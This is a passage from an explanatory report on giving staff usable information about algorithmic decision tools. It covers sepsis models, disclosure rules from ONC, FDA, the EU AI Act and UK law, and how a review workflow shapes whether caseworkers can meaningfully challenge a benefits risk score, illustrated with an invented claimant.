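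Michigan's results don't apply to every hospital either. In a later evaluation, researchers from three universities found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital can't adjust for this just by putting its own base rate into the formula, because the model was also worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it where sepsis was more common.

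Epic has since released a second version of the model, so the 2021 study is a poor guide to how often an alert is right today. A hospital needs results for the version it is running.

### Documents written for users

Some organisations have tried to write documentation for the people who use a tool. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) first made its Model Facts label for a model called Sepsis Watch. The institute let anyone copy and adapt the label, and American regulators cited it several times when they wrote their own requirements, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

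Those requirements came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the standards for certified patient record software in the United States. From January 2025, companies that offered a predictive tool with this software had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, whom it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and what its known risks were. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the information had to be in plain language but could be provided through a link instead of on the main screen.

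Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to publish how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It has a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part. DWP has published a record for its advances model. An employee could learn more about the system from that record than from the screen, but still wouldn't know whether the model had referred the request they were deciding.

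### Whether staff read them

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the source attributes, partly because it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one (Federal Register, 2025). It added that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with them. ONC had once estimated that its transparency rules could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, because hospitals would make more use of better models, but it now said it had found no evidence of such benefits.

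This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the attributes had been available for less than a year, and ONC gave no figures for how often anyone opened them and cited no test of whether readers understood them. The point about time and technical background came from a letter by the software developers' association, whose members wanted the requirement removed. Still, it is plausible, since some of Douglas County's caseworkers hadn't read the materials on their risk score either.

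A large majority of commenters opposed removing the requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), and some argued that the real readers of the attributes were the teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

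ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the source attributes, effective 28 December (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). ONC kept this proposal but retreated on many others, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. It may return to AI oversight in a later rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

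ONC is probably right that few nurses would open a list of 31 items during a shift. But a hospital's safety team needs that list to write the two or three sentences that a nurse would read, and will now have to get it from the supplier by contract.

### Why suppliers hold information back

Trade secrets are one reason. Many commenters on the original American rule feared that it would expose proprietary information, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*. ONC replied that it saw no new risks of that kind. Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*. The developers' association later complained that the rule put strict demands on certified record software but not on similar AI sold by other companies. That is a fair complaint about the rule's reach, but it could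 equally support extending the rule to those companies.

Suppliers may overstate the need for secrecy about hit rates. Wong and colleagues tested a proprietary model by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients, and any organisation that can get scores and outcomes can do the same. Explaining individual scores is more sensitive, because a rival who saw the points behind thousands of claims like Ms A's could work out much of the formula. But a supplier can list a tool's inputs and let the office publish the tool's hit rates without revealing how the tool weighs each input.

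Suppliers also argue that too much detail overwhelms staff. A long document on a busy screen does overwhelm them, which is a good reason to give them a shorter version. It doesn't justify withholding the original from the people who would write that version.

### Converting a claim

A data analyst and an experienced caseworker could do the conversion together in four steps.

1. **Extract each claim.** Copy every factual statement from the fact sheet, model card and tender answers onto its own line. "Validated on 60,000 complete claims with excellent accuracy" contains at least two claims, and the second is too vague to check.
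2. **Ask the supplier about each one.** Which people did the test cover, and whom did it leave out? When did the supplier run it, and on which version? What threshold did it use? What did it compare the result with?
3. **Run a local validation.** This is a test of the tool's accuracy on the organisation's own cases.
4. **Rewrite the claim for the desk.** Use counts from the local validation where possible, and drop any claim that couldn't change what staff do.

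The supplier should also say what each percentage is a percentage of. Health Education England writes that a common blood test for prostate cancer has a 75 percent false positive rate. By the textbook definition, this would mean that 75 percent of men without cancer test positive, but it more plausibly means that 75 percent of the men who test positive don't have cancer. A doctor advising a patient who has just tested positive can use the second statement directly, but would need a base rate to use the first.

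Suppose Ms A's office asks about the 60,000 complete claims. The supplier replies that it tested the tool in 2023 on claims from two large cities, after removing those with missing monthly earnings. Self-employed people have no payroll feed, so the test excluded all of them, although the word "complete" had looked like a sign of quality.

A supplier may be unable to answer because the person who ran the test has left or nobody kept the details. The office should then record the claim as unsupported and keep it off staff screens.

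### Running a local validation

The office's review of 10,000 claims was a local validation, and few organisations could afford one so thorough. A cheaper version would go like this:

1. Fix the version of the tool and its thresholds, and choose a recent period.
2. Score each claim using only the information that was available when staff decided it. Later documents would make the tool look better than it was.
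3. Investigate all the red and amber claims and a random sample of the green ones. Hide the colours from the investigators, so that a red label doesn't make them look harder.
4. Count the overpayments for each colour, and separately for groups such as self-employed people.

With 1,000 green claims in the sample, the office would investigate 1,650 claims instead of 10,000. If it found four overpayments among those greens, it would estimate about 37 among all 9,350, with a 95 percent interval from about 15 to 96. The tool could therefore plausibly be catching anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent of overpayments. Staff should know that the office will have a good estimate of how often a red rating is right, but only a rough one of how much the tool misses.

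The best time to validate a new tool is before staff see its output. The office can run it silently for a few months, storing the scores while caseworkers decide as before. Once caseworkers can see the colours, the results become harder to interpret. A hospital has an additional problem, because staff may treat a flagged patient early enough to prevent the predicted outcome, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

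### Three sentences before and after

The invented office can now replace three of the supplier's sentences:

| Supplier's sentence | Sentence for the desk |
|---|---|
| "The tool is 94.7 percent accurate." | "Last year we were overpaying 75 of the 150 claims marked red and 85 of the 500 marked amber." |
| "The tool detects 80 percent of overpayments." | "Last year we were overpaying 40 claims that the tool had marked green. If something in a green claim looks wrong, look into it." |
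| "Validated on 60,000 complete claims." | "The supplier did not test this tool on self-employed people. For them, decide on documents and not on the colour." |

The first replacement gives the hit rates, which can't be seen from the accuracy figure. The second uses the same fact as the supplier's sentence, since finding 160 of 200 overpayments means missing 40, but is worded so that staff don't assume green means correct. It includes no instruction to check every green claim, because only one in about 230 is overpaid.

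The third makes the most difference to Ms A because, before her caseworker opens the file, it gives them a reason to ask for accounts instead of suspending the payment. It should appear only on claims from self-employed people.

Each sentence needs a date and a version number, and somebody has to be responsible for replacing it.

### What to require by contract

With the federal requirement gone, Nonalgorithmic advises American hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. Commenters on the rule warned that suppliers might start charging extra for things that certification used to guarantee, so a buyer has most bargaining power before it signs. For a benefits office, the contract should at least require the supplier to:

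- state the population, date, threshold and comparison behind every performance figure;
- list the tool's inputs, and what it does when each one is missing;
- store the score, inputs and model version for every case, and let the office export them;
- allow the office to validate the tool and share the results with its staff and with other offices;
- give written notice before changing the model, its inputs or its thresholds, with enough time for the office to repeat the validation.

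Notice of changes is easy to overlook, because a new version can look identical to the old one on screen. Suppose an update raises every score in Ms A's office by three points while the red threshold stays at 70. Claims that used to score 67, 68 or 69 now turn red. If there are 60 of these, 12 of them overpaid, the number of red claims rises from 150 to 210 and the number of overpaid claims among them rises from 75 to 87. The hit rate has fallen from 50 to 41 percent, but the notice on the screen still shows 75 of 150.

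The office should also keep its own record of how often staff reverse the tool's output, because a supplier's test can't include that. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a pilot in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians then reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84 percent. A reversal doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, since reviewers can be too generous, but a rate that high is a good reason to investigate.

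If an update arrives before the office can repeat its validation, the office should remove the old hit rate and tell staff: "The supplier changed this tool on 1 March. We do not yet know how often a red result is correct."

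## What the law requires staff to be given

A contract gets an office only what its buyers thought to ask for, whereas a legal duty could cover every office that uses such a tool, including those with bad contracts. The most detailed official text on what staff should see comes from American medicine, but it doesn't require anyone to supply anything.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Its purpose must include enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that the professional is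 not meant to rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published its current reading of these conditions on 29 January 2026. To meet the last one, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that the software or its labelling supply:

1. the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
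2. the inputs it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
3. a plain account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the study results, so that professionals can judge whether it suits their own patients;
4. relevant information about this patient, and what is known and unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

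Only the last item concerns the individual patient. If Ms A's benefits tool had followed it, her caseworker would have learned on the first day that the tool had no September earnings for her. But it would not have exposed Allegheny County's false zeros, because the software there never detected them.

FDA wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and keep the rest available, including for proprietary software. The description of the algorithm can be fairly short. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), the new guidance relaxed the 2022 version by asking only for enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. A nurse is more likely to read a short description than a long one, but the developer decides how much detail is enough.

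### Two examples that pass and two that fail

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record and compares them with clinical practice guidelines. The doctor can see which guidelines it used and how the patient's details match the criteria for each option. The output also shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor who disagrees can open the guideline and check the match without knowing anything about the software's code.

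In the lung example, a program uses the age and average daily step count of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to suggest follow-up options, such as an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test. The doctor has no guideline to consult, but can see the date of the measurement and how the patient's averages over time compare with those of similar people in the database. The program also lists limitations, such as days with no step count or large swings from day to day. If a patient's average has dropped by half but the step counter recorded nothing on 12 of the past 30 days, the doctor can ask whether the patient was ill or had left the device in a drawer.

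FDA's two failing examples don't give the doctor enough information to check the recommendation. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the doctor can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs, but it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

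### A condition for exemption

The guidance is not binding on FDA or anyone else, and developers can meet the statutory condition in other ways. Developers still have a reason to follow it, because software that fails any of the four conditions remains a medical device, which FDA can regulate, although the agency sometimes chooses not to enforce the rules. A developer that withholds the four items weakens its case for exemption but doesn't break a duty to inform nurses, and nurses have no right to demand the information.

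The guidance therefore gives the most detail about software that is not regulated as a device. A program that reads X-rays is a device no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its results, and FDA covers the rules for devices in other documents.

Software can also count as a device because the decision it supports is urgent. FDA holds that a program for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when staff must act urgently. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, like the one that flagged Adam Hart's patient, is therefore a device even if it displays its reasons. FDA would not regulate a program that estimates the risk of a future heart attack or similar event, but it would regulate one that estimates that risk for the next 24 hours.

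The 2022 version of the guidance also counted time pressure under the condition about supporting recommendations. FDA removed it from that condition in January, and Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) took this to mean that more software would escape regulation. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that time pressure still counts under the condition about independent review. The law firm Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach hasn't changed.

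Critics have long said that the approach goes beyond what Congress wrote. The CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA to withdraw the 2022 version and accused the agency of "doing an end run" around the limits Congress had set, according to BioWorld's *CDS Coalition petitions FDA to rewrite clinical decision support final guidance*. McCarty (2023), in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*, reports a similar petition from law professor Barbara Evans. The statute doesn't mention urgency, a point that Covington says some critics have raised. Covington adds that FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". Cooley, another firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004.

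Cooley is right that one old paper is weak support. But doctors' experience with quick decisions doesn't show that they can check software quickly, and they can't review a recommendation without time to read the reasons for it, whether or not the statute mentions urgency. The missing definition is a bigger problem. A forecast for the next 24 hours may leave a doctor several hours to check it, while staff in Duke's trial of source-linked summaries finished a case in about six minutes. FDA could have compared the time available with the time a check takes. That test would have kept the sepsis alarm under regulation and might have exempted some of the 24-hour forecasts.

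The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which writes summaries and advice. FDA (2026), a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October, sets no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Groups representing healthcare providers replied that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers can reasonably be held responsible for how a product performs on average, but they could not have told Hart that his patient had a dialysis catheter.

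### The EU AI Act

Unlike the FDA's guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding, and it covers far more kinds of work. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, migration, education and employment. They also include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. If Ms A's office were in the EU, her tool would almost certainly count as high-risk.

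Article 13 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to give the organisation instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how that was measured, the known circumstances that could affect its performance, and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and the input data it requires. The supplier of Ms A's tool might therefore have had to disclose that it never tested the tool on self-employed people. But the article doesn't explicitly require the supplier to state the share of flags that prove right. A supplier could report 94.7 percent accuracy and define the measure correctly without telling Ms A's caseworker how often a red label is right.

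Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in a particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A reminder seems a weak defence against a bias that affected even experienced radiologists, but the ability to reverse a recommendation is valuable.

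The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. If such a rule had applied in Jacksonville, two officers would have had to confirm the match with Jalil Richardson, but his time cards would have been a stronger check than two officers comparing the same photographs.

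Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. But the deployer chooses who oversees the system, so an office could train a central team of three, authorise that team to reverse the tool's recommendations, and give caseworkers only a coloured label.

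Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person believes has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. To answer Ms A properly, an office would need roughly the same information her caseworker needed before the decision. But the right arises only after the decision is made, so the office could suspend her payment first and gather the reasons later.

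Most of these requirements do not apply yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from that August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems for uses such as migration, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. National Law Review lists law enforcement among the December 2027 uses and medical devices among the regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the definition of high risk in their chapter, so it is doubtful that anyone could rely on it before those dates.

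Suppliers will also need technical standards that turn "correctly interpret" into something they can build and test, and the one on oversight is at an early stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft that European standards bodies sent out for comment in May 2026, covers only the automatic recording of events. Transparency and human oversight have a separate draft. Serbia's standards institute registered its version of that draft as a new project only in March, according to its project page, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (ISS, 2026). The oversight standard won't be specific to any sector, so someone will still have to work out what a benefits caseworker needs.

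### When the score is the decision

EU data protection law already applies, and its strongest protections depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make them only if the person affected explicitly consents, a contract requires it, or a law permits it and includes safeguards. Having an employee approve each result may not be enough to avoid these restrictions.

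The EU's Court of Justice limited that escape in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been worked out, SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and said the decision was the lender's. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also reasoned that if only the lender had made a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe one and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

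If an office in the EU bought its scores from an outside company and suspended 148 of 150 red claims, the company's score could count as the decision, even though a caseworker had clicked a button each time. If caseworkers had instead suspended 60 and asked for documents in the other 90, the argument that the score was the decision would be much weaker. The court set no percentage, so the answer depends on what staff do in practice, even if the procedure manual gives them the final word.

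A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

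That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weaknesses as the £50 example in Ms A's claim. The ruling is more helpful on secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Ms A's office pays in pounds, so British law would apply to her claim. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. Parliament has since written its own test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means the automated evaluation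 of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can add to the test through regulations.

The new rules, in force since February 2026, are looser than the EU's. An organisation can make most solely automated decisions if it provides safeguards, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must give the person information about the decision and let them put their case, contest the outcome and have a human intervene.

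The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that real involvement requires reviewers to weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO put this guidance under review after the Act passed, so the details may change.

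A caseworker who sees a red label and suspends Ms A's payment would probably fail this test, while one who opens her bank statement and phones her would pass. A high rate of agreement, such as Home Office officers had with the green visa labels, is harder to interpret, so the ICO would need evidence of what the officers looked at.

The test looks at what the reviewer does, and it doesn't entitle the reviewer to any information. DWP's employees decide on advances without seeing the model's risk rating or its reasons, but they might well pass because they have to assess each request themselves. If Ms A's caseworker is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Ms A loses the safeguards that apply to solely automated decisions. A more careful office can therefore have to tell her less about the tool. In the EU, Article 86 should partly fix this for high-risk systems,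 because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the output.

### Who receives what

| Rule | Who supplies it | Who receives it | What they receive | About the system or the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance (voluntary) | Developer | Health professional | Purpose, inputs, testing, and known gaps in the patient's data | Both |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supplier | Organisation | Instructions for use, including accuracy and limitations | System |
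| AI Act, Article 14 | Supplier, through the organisation | People assigned to oversight | A system they can interpret and overrule | System, with a power to overrule it in each case |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation | People assigned to oversight | Training, authority and support | System |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation | Affected person | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Case |
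| EU data protection law | Whoever makes the automated decision | Affected person | How the procedure used their data | Case |
| UK Act of 2025 | Organisation | Affected person | Information about a solely automated decision, and a way to contest it | Case |

Under the binding rules, the organisation receives information about the system and the affected person receives information about the case. The 31 source attributes that American rules required until December 2026 were also about the system. Only the FDA's guidance describes giving the operator information about the case, and it is voluntary, limited to medicine, and written for software that isn't meant for urgent decisions.

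None of these rules would guarantee Ms A's caseworker the facts that mattered most in her claim: the hit rate for red, the tool's estimate of her September earnings, and the effect of that estimate on the recommendation. A supplier could comply with Article 13 without disclosing the hit rate. Ms A might get the other two facts by asking for an explanation of an automated decision, but by then she could have lost a month's income.

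The rules also set no minimum time per case. Article 26 requires "support" for the people who oversee a system, and the ICO expects those people to consider all the available data, but a manager could provide every document on the FDA's list and still expect a decision in three minutes.

An office can copy the FDA's four items into its next contract without waiting for legislators, with one change for benefits work: the supplier must show missing and estimated inputs on the caseworker's screen before anyone can suspend a payment. The office can also write the explanation Ms A might later request and give it to the caseworker first. If nobody in the office can write it, the caseworker has no good basis for suspending her payment.

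## Making and recording a challenge

Go back to the October morning when Ms A's invented claim first came up red, before anyone had asked for her accounts. Her caseworker has the file, the score of 71 and a recommendation to suspend payment. She could work through the claim in this order:

1. Form a first view. Read the file without the score, and write one line on what to do and which fact matters most.
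2. Read the recommendation, including the outcome it predicts, its hit rate and its distance from the threshold.
3. Check the decisive facts. Open the records behind the one or two inputs that added most to the score.
4. Look for gaps. Find out which values the tool estimated or took from an old record, and whether a different value would change the action.
5. Decide whether to accept, amend, seek information, escalate or reject.

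The third step covers only one or two inputs because people who try to check everything tend to do it badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks or on the kinds of mistake they had learned to expect from the system.

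In the fifth step, the caseworker accepts a recommendation by taking the recommended action because the checks support it. She amends it when she agrees there may be a problem but changes the action, for instance by suspending only the part of a payment in doubt. She seeks information when a fact she can get would settle the choice, and escalates when the decision needs knowledge or authority she lacks. She rejects a red label by paying the claim as normal. Ms A can supply her September accounts, which would probably settle whether the label should be red, so the caseworker should ask for them. Asking for them is also an override, because the tool recommended suspension.

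A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would force her to choose between stopping Ms A's money and dropping the matter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision among the ways a person can intervene. The software needs a button for each of these that the office wants staff to use.

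### Seeing the case before the recommendation

A caseworker who has already read "suspend payment" may see the £1,600 in Ms A's bank account as evidence of undeclared work. If she reads the file first, she may just wonder what the £600 was for. The EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage doctors to make their own judgement before they see the AI system's, and says this can reduce automation bias. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos supports a version of this. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants relied less on wrong advice when they saw explanations after a delay, on request or only after making a decision, though some overreliance remained.

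People can also become attached to their first view. Perhaps for this reason, teams in Douglas County, who saw the scores only after discussing a report, rarely changed their decisions. Half the red labels in Ms A's office are right, so a caseworker who never changes her mind after seeing one will miss overpayments. Her first line should therefore include the fact that matters most. If she has written "depends on September earnings", she has a reason to check how the tool used them, whatever her first view was.

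Hiding the colour is hard in the invented office because the caseworker receives only red and amber claims, so she knows before opening one that it isn't green. The office could mix in the random sample of green claims that it needs to investigate anyway.

If a first view takes three minutes, the office's 650 red and amber claims would take 32.5 hours a year. A wrongful suspension takes three hours to put right, so first views would save more time than they take if they prevented 11 of the 75 wrongful suspensions that would result from obeying every red label. That seems achievable, though nobody has measured it in a benefits office. The office can also compare the first view with the final decision. When a caseworker moves from "ask for documents" to "suspend" and records no new fact, the colour probably changed her mind.

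Showing both together makes more sense when the label only decides which team handles a claim, or when the operator has seconds to act.

### Power, information, self-control and intentions

Staff need more than information to challenge a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Faas and colleagues, argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly.

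Adam Hart, the nurse who spotted the dialysis catheter, met every condition except the first. People with the formal power to intervene may still be unable to use it. Boeing designed its MCAS software to adjust the tail of the 737 MAX automatically and assumed that pilots would handle anything unusual. EDPS says that the software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and that pilots with little information and inadequate training hesitated or struggled to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

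Self-control fails when the operator is exhausted, drunk or distracted. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators also blamed Uber's design, which did too little to make sure she was paying attention. A caseworker on her fifteenth claim of the day has a milder version of the same problem, and her manager can do more about it than she can.

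EDPS calls this third condition agency, meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. It points out that they may hold back because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves right. Suppose Ms A's caseworker keeps paying her and the accounts reveal an overpayment. If the office reprimands the caseworker for that but never reprimands anyone for a wrongful suspension, the caseworker will learn to suspend payments.

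Whether staff act on good intentions also depends on their employer. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about recruitment or lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Robodebt's managers set targets for the number of debt notices, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. Telling these employees to be more careful would have achieved little while the targets remained.

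### Poland's jobseeker profiling

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on facts such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person received. Advisers had the authority to change the category.

EDPS does not report how many categories advisers changed, but it gives reasons to expect that they changed few. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system. The way the system presented its output also made it hard for them to judge whether a category suited the client. EDPS concludes that advisers could not intervene meaningfully, despite their formal role.

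The Polish advisers often lacked both power and information, and their workload left them little chance to use any they did have. More training would not have helped an adviser whose manager had banned overrides. Permission to override would not have been enough for an adviser who couldn't tell what a category was based on, because they could not give a reason for changing it.

An office with a low override rate may have any of these problems, or none. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. As with the Home Office's green visa labels, that figure alone doesn't show whether anyone checked the cases. An auditor would also need records of what the officers looked at and a test of how well their overrides turn out.

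### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next immigration action officials should consider for a person. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests before it received documents on how the tool works. The training materials mention recommendations about deportations, the conditions of immigration bail and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit.

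According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than to reverse an acceptance. The shorter time limit for acceptances may have a practical purpose, since accepting a recommendation can trigger other work, but it leaves less time to correct a mistake that could get someone wrongly deported.

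The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one and can accept or reject it, and that there are no targets for either. Having no targets removes one source of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes longer than accepting it. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and needs two minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting half of them would take her an hour more than accepting them all. Privacy International gives no acceptance rates, so the effect on real decisions is unknown. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, as one would expect from this design.

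Organisations have good reason to ask staff why they reject recommendations, because the answers can expose faults in the tool and having to explain can stop staff from rejecting advice on a whim or out of prejudice. But if staff can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, nobody can later tell whether they considered it carefully. In Britain this could also be a legal problem, since the Information Commissioner's Office expects organisations to show that reviewers genuinely assessed the output.

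If staff must give a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, both choices take the same effort. At one minute per reason, the invented office's 650 red and amber claims would take about 11 hours a year. Staff will, however, start pasting in "agree with tool". The form can make this harder by asking for one fact the caseworker checked and where she found it.

An office could also base the work required on the action staff take, regardless of what the tool recommended. In Ms A's office, asking for documents might take one written line, while suspending a payment would take a full reason and a second caseworker's agreement. Staff who followed a red label would do more work than those who departed from it. This makes staff more likely to keep paying, which is reasonable where a wrong suspension can leave someone without food. In child protection, closing a report may be the more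 dangerous choice, so it would need a second person's agreement whether the family's score was high or low.

EDPS calls this kind of second check the four-eyes principle and describes two forms. A colleague can review the first person's decision, or two people can assess the case separately without seeing each other's answers. Separate assessments avoid the influence of the first opinion but take longer. If caseworkers proposed 60 suspensions a year and a separate assessment took ten minutes, the office would need a manageable ten hours a year. Doing the same for all 10,000 claims would take about 1,670 hours.

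### Questions that prompt the caseworker

Software can also put questions to the caseworker before she decides. Fischer and colleagues sort such questions into ten types, drawing on the Socratic method used in teaching and on the questions people ask about AI systems. Their examples come mainly from medicine. For Ms A's claim, the ten types might produce these:

| Subject of the question | Question for Ms A's caseworker |
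|---|---|
| Information about the case | Is £900 what Ms A earned in September, or an average? |
| Relevance of the data | What does a late reply in July show about her earnings? |
| The data behind the model | How many self-employed people did the supplier test it on? |
| The step from data to recommendation | Does £1,600 in the bank mean that she earned £1,600? |
| Alternatives | What could we do instead of suspending payment? |
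| The caseworker's assumptions | Would this bank statement look odd if the claim were green? |
| The wishes of the person affected | How would Ms A prefer to show us her earnings? |
| Consequences | What will she live on if we stop her money? |
| Smaller changes that could help | Would monthly accounts prevent this problem next time? |
| How the model behaves | What would the label be if the score were two points lower? |

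Ten questions on every claim would be too many. A medical researcher or surgeon whom Fischer and colleagues consulted said that questions should help and not irritate, and staff who see the same list every day will soon click through it. The first and fourth questions are the best for Ms A because their answers could change what the caseworker does. Software could generate the first whenever it had filled in a missing value.

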